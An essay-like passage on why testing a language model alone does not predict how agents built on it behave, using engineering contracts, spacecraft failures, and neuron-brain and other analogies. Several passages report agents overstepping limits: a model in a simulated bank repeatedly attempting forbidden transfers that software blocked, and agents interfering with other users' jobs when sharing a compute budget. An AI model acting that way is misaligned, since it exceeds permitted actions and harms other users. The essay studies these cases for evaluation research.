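Suppose the system's input is at most 1 volt. If A comes first, its output is at most 2 volts, which satisfies B's assumption, so the pair multiplies the input by 20. If B comes first, it may send A up to 10 volts, which violates A's assumption. An engineer can find this mismatch by comparing the contracts, without connecting the amplifiers.

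If an assumption is false, the component's guarantee no longer applies, though the component won't necessarily fail. Amplifier A only puts out less than it should, but another amplifier with the same contract might burn out.

The argument needs more care when components depend on each other in a loop. Suppose each of two components is guaranteed to keep its output below 10 as long as the other's output is below 10. If both contracts refer to the same instant, both outputs could be 50 without breaking either contract. The argument works if both outputs start below 10 and each guarantee depends only on the other component's output one step earlier, because then neither output can be the first to reach 10.

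### Two spacecraft whose parts met their specifications

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance unit used software from Ariane 4, which converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed in its first seconds of flight to exceed this limit, and its engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number exceeded the limit. The guidance unit then shut down, as its specification required after such an error.

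The rocket carried a backup unit, but it ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the guidance unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply to one side. Having two units protected the rocket against a random hardware fault, but not against a software mistake they shared.

The official inquiry, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the guidance unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. In contract terms, the old software assumed a limited horizontal speed, and nobody had checked that assumption against the new rocket. The inquiry also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data could have revealed the problem.

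NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it began its descent. The lander sent no data on the way down, so the cause is not certain, but a review board concluded that the software most likely shut off the engines too early. The software was supposed to shut them off when sensors in the lander's legs detected touchdown. Tests had shown that the jolt of unfolding the legs, which was planned for about 1,500 metres up, could briefly trigger the sensors. The software stored any such signal, and when it began to use the sensor data at 40 metres, it would have found a touchdown already recorded and shut off the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

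The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software met its written requirements, but those requirements did not mention the false signals. Engineers had tested the unfolding on the ground with incorrectly wired sensors, and did not repeat the test after fixing the wiring.

### Is safety a property of parts at all?

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but whether that is safe depends on what the rest of the system does. She therefore recommends that engineers start with the accidents they want to prevent and work out which interactions between parts could cause them. For the lander, engineers would start with the rule that the engines must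 not stop before touchdown, then look for anything that could make the software stop them early.

The two accidents support this view, but component tests are still necessary. If a system depends on a part that has no spare and fails 10% of the time, the system can't work more than 90% of the time. Testing parts separately also takes far fewer tests. If each of ten parts can meet ten conditions, testing each part under every condition takes 100 tests, whereas testing every combination takes ten billion. And when a component fails a test on its own, engineers know where to look for the fault. Ron and colleagues eliminated 21 of their 69 AI-written programs with checks of at most 200 cases each, before running the million-case test on the others.

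Even for Ariane 5, engineers could have found the problem by testing the guidance unit alone with data from the new trajectory. But to choose that test, they would have had to consider how the whole rocket would fly.

### What could a language model guarantee?

Some contracts for a model are easy to state. For example, a developer might require that whenever the input is within a certain length, the output is a correctly formatted request for one of three tools. Software can enforce this by blocking any output that does not fit the format, but a correctly formatted request can still be the wrong one.

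A scaffold can sometimes provide a stronger guarantee, because its contract need not assume anything about the model. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, for example, software blocked every forbidden transfer, even though the model kept attempting them. The argument for safety is sound as long as code can recognise the harmful action and the agent has no other way to carry it out.

A contract for a model's text is much harder to write. No simple program can check a guarantee that the model will not mislead a customer. Assumptions about the input are also hard to specify. When one of Gringras's scaffolds split up multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, which broke an assumption that nobody had written down. An engineer can test an amplifier at a few voltages and be fairly sure how it will behave between them, but developers can't do the same with text, because a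 small change in wording can change a model's answer.

A statistical contract is more realistic. If a tester draws 300 inputs at random from a population and the model breaks a rule on none of them, the tester can be 95% confident that it would break the rule on less than about 1% of that population. The test no longer supports this guarantee if a new scaffold sends the model different inputs, or if an attacker searches for inputs on which it fails.

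Zhang and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an agent's score should also publish a "Harness Card" describing its scaffold. The card would list, for example, the tools, what the scaffold keeps in the model's input, when it retries a failed step, how it checks outputs, and which actions need human approval. Other developers could then see how their configuration differs from the tested one, but not how much each difference matters.

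To measure that, Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks and stopping rules. The number of tests grows quickly. Five models, five scaffolds and four sets of tools make 100 configurations, and any update to a model creates more. A company that plans to use only one configuration would do better to spend most of its effort testing that one.

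But the company may not control every part of its configuration. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh describe a workplace chatbot whose components come from several suppliers. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a crisis response, and the employee gets a formal report on file. A test of the language model would show only that it responds suitably to a crisis.

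Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow information through the whole chain and examine how each component changes it. This is still an untested research agenda, and each supplier can usually see only its own components. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025) argue that evaluators should disturb agents as well as observe them. In the chatbot, an auditor could change the outside service's verdict from "crisis" to "no crisis", leave everything else the same, and see whether the system still files a report.

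## Is a language model to an agent as a neuron is to a brain?

Tests of single neurons often fail to show what a brain will do, and tests of language models often fail to show what agents will do. This suggests an argument by analogy:

1. Tests of an isolated neuron do not show how the brain it belongs to will behave.
2. A language model is to an agent as a neuron is to a brain.
3. So tests of an isolated model do not show how an agent built on it will behave.

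The first premise is roughly right, with exceptions such as the pacemaker neuron that largely sets the speed of the lobster's stomach rhythm. The second premise is doubtful. Models may resemble neurons in many ways, but the conclusion follows only if models share the features that make tests of neurons misleading.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, compare neurons to the components inside a model, not to the whole model. They borrow an example from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first observe what a model does in many settings and then look for the mechanisms behind it.

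### What the comparison gets right

Feedback can make both neurons and models do things they never do alone. Some of the lobster's neurons fire in bursts only because they rebound after other cells inhibit them. A model in an agent receives the results of its earlier outputs as input, and a record full of mistakes can lead it to make more.

Both also depend on memory outside themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a model retains nothing between chat sessions, whereas an agent and its environment both carry traces of what the agent has done. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model that can take in only a finite amount of text is equivalent to a finite state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot check whether brackets match in texts of every length, because it eventually runs out of states for keeping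 count. The agent could do this check, though, if its scaffold gave the model an unlimited file for notes.

This limit matters little in practice, because a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and no real file is unlimited. The number of possible inputs is a bigger problem for testers, who can try only a tiny fraction of those a scaffold might send.

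A scaffold can also draw out abilities that a direct question misses. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by Yao and colleagues with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The scaffold had a model propose several partial solutions, judge them and continue with the best. The model's success rate rose from about 7% to as much as 74%.

### Where it breaks down

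A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and losing one rarely matters. An agent often has only one model and cannot do its task without it. Software developers see how much depends on the model when they replace it with canned replies to test the scaffold. *Behavioral Testing for Agents* (Donheiser, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that passes every such test but searches the web whenever a user says hello. The tests cannot catch this because the model decides when to search, and the canned replies have replaced it.

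Different models also behave differently in the same scaffold. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studied agents built on six models, each run for ten cycles with a memory and feedback from its own earlier output. People replied only when an agent asked them something. A single answer from a model would not have shown what the agent did over ten cycles, which supports the comparison with neurons. But the agents' use of the memory tool ranged from 16 operations with Grok-4 to about 39 with Opus 4.1, so their behavior depended a good deal on the model. In comparisons of agents built on models of varied strength, the model likewise accounts for most of the variation in scores.

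A model's output is also much easier to interpret than a neuron's. A model produces text and requests to use tools both in tests and in agents, so a tester can ask it to plan a project or write a program and judge the result. A neuron produces spikes, whose effects depend on the cells that receive them. A tester can also ask a model what it would do in a given situation, which is impossible with a neuron, though the model's answer may be wrong.

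The most important difference for testing is that neurons change and models usually don't. The mouse neurons that Fernandez and colleagues studied responded differently in a slice and in the living animal. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed while people use it. A language model's own activity does not directly affect it, which Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, count against its autonomy. Fixed weights help a tester, because if we give the same model alone the exact input that a scaffold sent it, with the same settings, each possible reply has the same probability as before.

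So when a fixed model behaves differently in an agent than it did in a test, the difference must come from its inputs or settings. Testers need to find out which inputs the model will receive, which can be very hard because those inputs depend on its earlier outputs, its tools and other people. But the model doesn't always stay fixed. Companies replace their models, sometimes without telling users, and a developer could keep training a model while it is in use.

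Finally, researchers can copy an agent, return it to an earlier point and run it again with one thing changed. They cannot do this with a living brain, and even genetically identical worms differ in how their neurons behave. The same input to an agent can produce different outputs, so testers need many runs to estimate how often something happens. They also need a simulated environment, because returning an agent to an earlier point does not undo its actions in the real world, such as sending an email.

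The second premise is therefore false in the ways that matter most. The conclusion is still partly true, but the experiments in which agents behaved differently from their models are much better evidence for it than the analogy is.

### Neurons inside the model

The comparison works better one level down, with the model as the brain and its components as the neurons, because a model, like a brain, has very many parts that each do little alone. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) says that researchers can read every number in a model and record the activity of every component, as if they had a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron, but still struggle to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also says that an engineer who knew everything about a model's architecture and training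 data might be unable to predict its responses.

Many writers would call the results emergent, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. Wei and colleagues (2022) used it for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses the example of three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right.

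Some of that jump may come from the scoring. If an answer has three digits and only a fully correct answer counts, the score is roughly the cube of the accuracy on each digit. Per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93% would produce the three scores, and these accuracies rise much more steadily than the scores do. Krakauer and colleagues report that some jumps disappear under smoother measures, although other studies question how general this is.

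Krakauer and colleagues argue that an ability is emergent when a new, simpler description can predict the system's behaviour while ignoring the details underneath. A jump or a surprise is not enough. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows without tracking its molecules. Their criterion is nearly the opposite of Bedau's weak emergence, which requires that there be no shortcut to predicting the behaviour. Brennan and Proekt's model of the worm is a good example of such a simpler description, because it forecasts motor commands from two variables.

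For systems that learn, Krakauer and colleagues also require researchers to look inside the system for the simpler description, because training adjusts every part of a language model separately and may have built an ability in piece by piece. One candidate is the internal picture of the board that a network seemed to form when it learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. But a later study described this picture as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network relied on it.

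*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) says that agency emerges when a model is coupled to an environment that turns its thinking into action. This is true in Wimsatt's sense of emergence, because what an agent does depends on how its parts are organised. Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard requires a few variables that describe the whole agent and forecast its behaviour without the text of every step. METR's time horizon comes close in one respect, because it forecasts success from the length of a task, but it summarises test results and does not identify anything inside the agent. An agent's behaviour can therefore be hard to predict from its model without being emergent in this stricter sense.

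### Engines, cortices and employees

Developers usually use other comparisons. Adobe's *What a Harness Is* calls the model an engine and the scaffold everything else that makes the car drivable. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare the model to an agent's cerebral cortex. It does most of the thinking, but the agent's beliefs, desires and plans are in text files that the scaffold feeds to it. We could also compare a model to an employee and the agent to a firm. These comparisons predict different results when a developer changes one part and keeps the other:

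| Comparison | New model, same scaffold | Same model, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron and brain | Almost nothing changes | The agent may behave completely differently |
| Engine and car | The agent becomes more or less capable but pursues the same goals | Most of the capability carries over |
| Cortex and the rest of the agent | The agent pursues the same goals with more or less skill | The goals change if the files do |
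| Employee and firm | Both skills and habits change | Skills carry over, but conduct depends on the firm's rules and checks |

The engine comparison is fairly good for capability, since Bulut could roughly predict the scores of new combinations of model and scaffold. But a model can also affect what an agent tries to do, unlike an engine, which has no effect on where a car goes. For instance, when agents shared a computing budget, agents running on some models interfered with other users' jobs, but those running on Opus 5 never did.

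Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's comparison explains how a scaffold can supply a goal. They describe agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Testing its model, GPT-3.5, without that description would have revealed no such goal. But some tendencies come from the model itself, which is a weakness of this comparison as well as the engine comparison.

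The employee comparison allows for both. It also fits the result from Huyut's simulated bank, where software blocked every forbidden transfer, since a firm can prevent some harm even if an employee is unreliable. But the comparison is misleading about supervision, because a second person in a firm may notice what the first missed, while the reviewer in the simulated bank was the same model and probably made the same mistakes.

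### Does "the model wants" mistake a part for a whole?

People often say that a model wants something, even when only an agent could act on the wish. In a 2003 book, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker criticised similar language about brains as a "mereological fallacy", which means ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. They wrote in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), "It is the aeroplane that flies, not its engines". In the same way, they say, the person, not the brain, thinks and decides.

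Bennett and Hacker's argument is about how words get their meaning. We say that a child thinks the cat is under the sofa because, for instance, she saw it run there and toddles over to look. A brain cannot toddle or look, so nothing it does could count as showing such a belief. They accept that a person can have a thought without showing it, but argue that it makes sense to ascribe thoughts only to something that could show them.

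The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding. In his view, saying that these parts "sort of" believe something helps scientists explain how they produce a person's behaviour. Bennett and Hacker answered that "sort of" believing explains nothing, and joked that a brain is also "sort of" an ocean because it has waves. Dennett's position seems stronger to the extent that such language leads scientists to testable predictions.

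John Searle objected that a brain is part of a person's body, not part of a person. He argued that if the mistake were about parts and wholes, we could avoid it by ascribing thoughts to the whole body, but nobody says "my body thinks". Bennett and Hacker replied that the relevant whole is the human being, which includes the brain. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter in Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* (2018), argues that their criticism fails by their own standards.

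Even if the criticism is right about brains, it may not apply to language models. Bennett and Hacker say that ascribing thoughts to a computer is a mistake, but not a mereological one. A speaker commits the mereological fallacy only by ascribing to a part something that the whole could have. If no AI system can want anything, "the model wants" is at best a figure of speech. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that agents have desires, then saying that GPT-3.5 wanted a Valentine's Day party commits the fallacy, because the desire belonged to the agent. And if models themselves can have some mental states, as *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues, "the model wants" may sometimes be literally true.

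*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, distinguishes a language model from the Assistant, a character whose words the model has learned to predict. According to the paper, it is "fraught" to ascribe goals to the model but sensible to ascribe them to the character. On this view, the model is related to the Assistant as an author is to a character, rather than as a part is to a whole, and someone who says that the model wants to help is confusing the two.

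*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of collecting abilities from separate components and crediting them all to "the system". One call to a model may make a plan, a database may store memories and another program may estimate confidence, but it doesn't follow that any one thing plans, remembers and has doubts. A whole can still have properties that its parts lack, so settling the question requires checking how the components work together.

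People often say "model" when they mean the whole agent. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls this usage confusing, and it can cause trouble when a company tests a model and then describes an agent built on it as safe.

For prediction, "the model wants X" is most useful as a claim that agents built on the model will tend to bring about X in many different scaffolds. Testers can check this claim without deciding whether models have minds, as long as someone makes it before the test. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me about the gap* explains why the timing matters. If an agent ignores a limit on what it may do, we can say success mattered more to it than the limit, and if it stops, we can say it understood the limit and decided to respect it. Both explanations sound plausible afterwards, but we couldn't have used either to predict what the agent would do.
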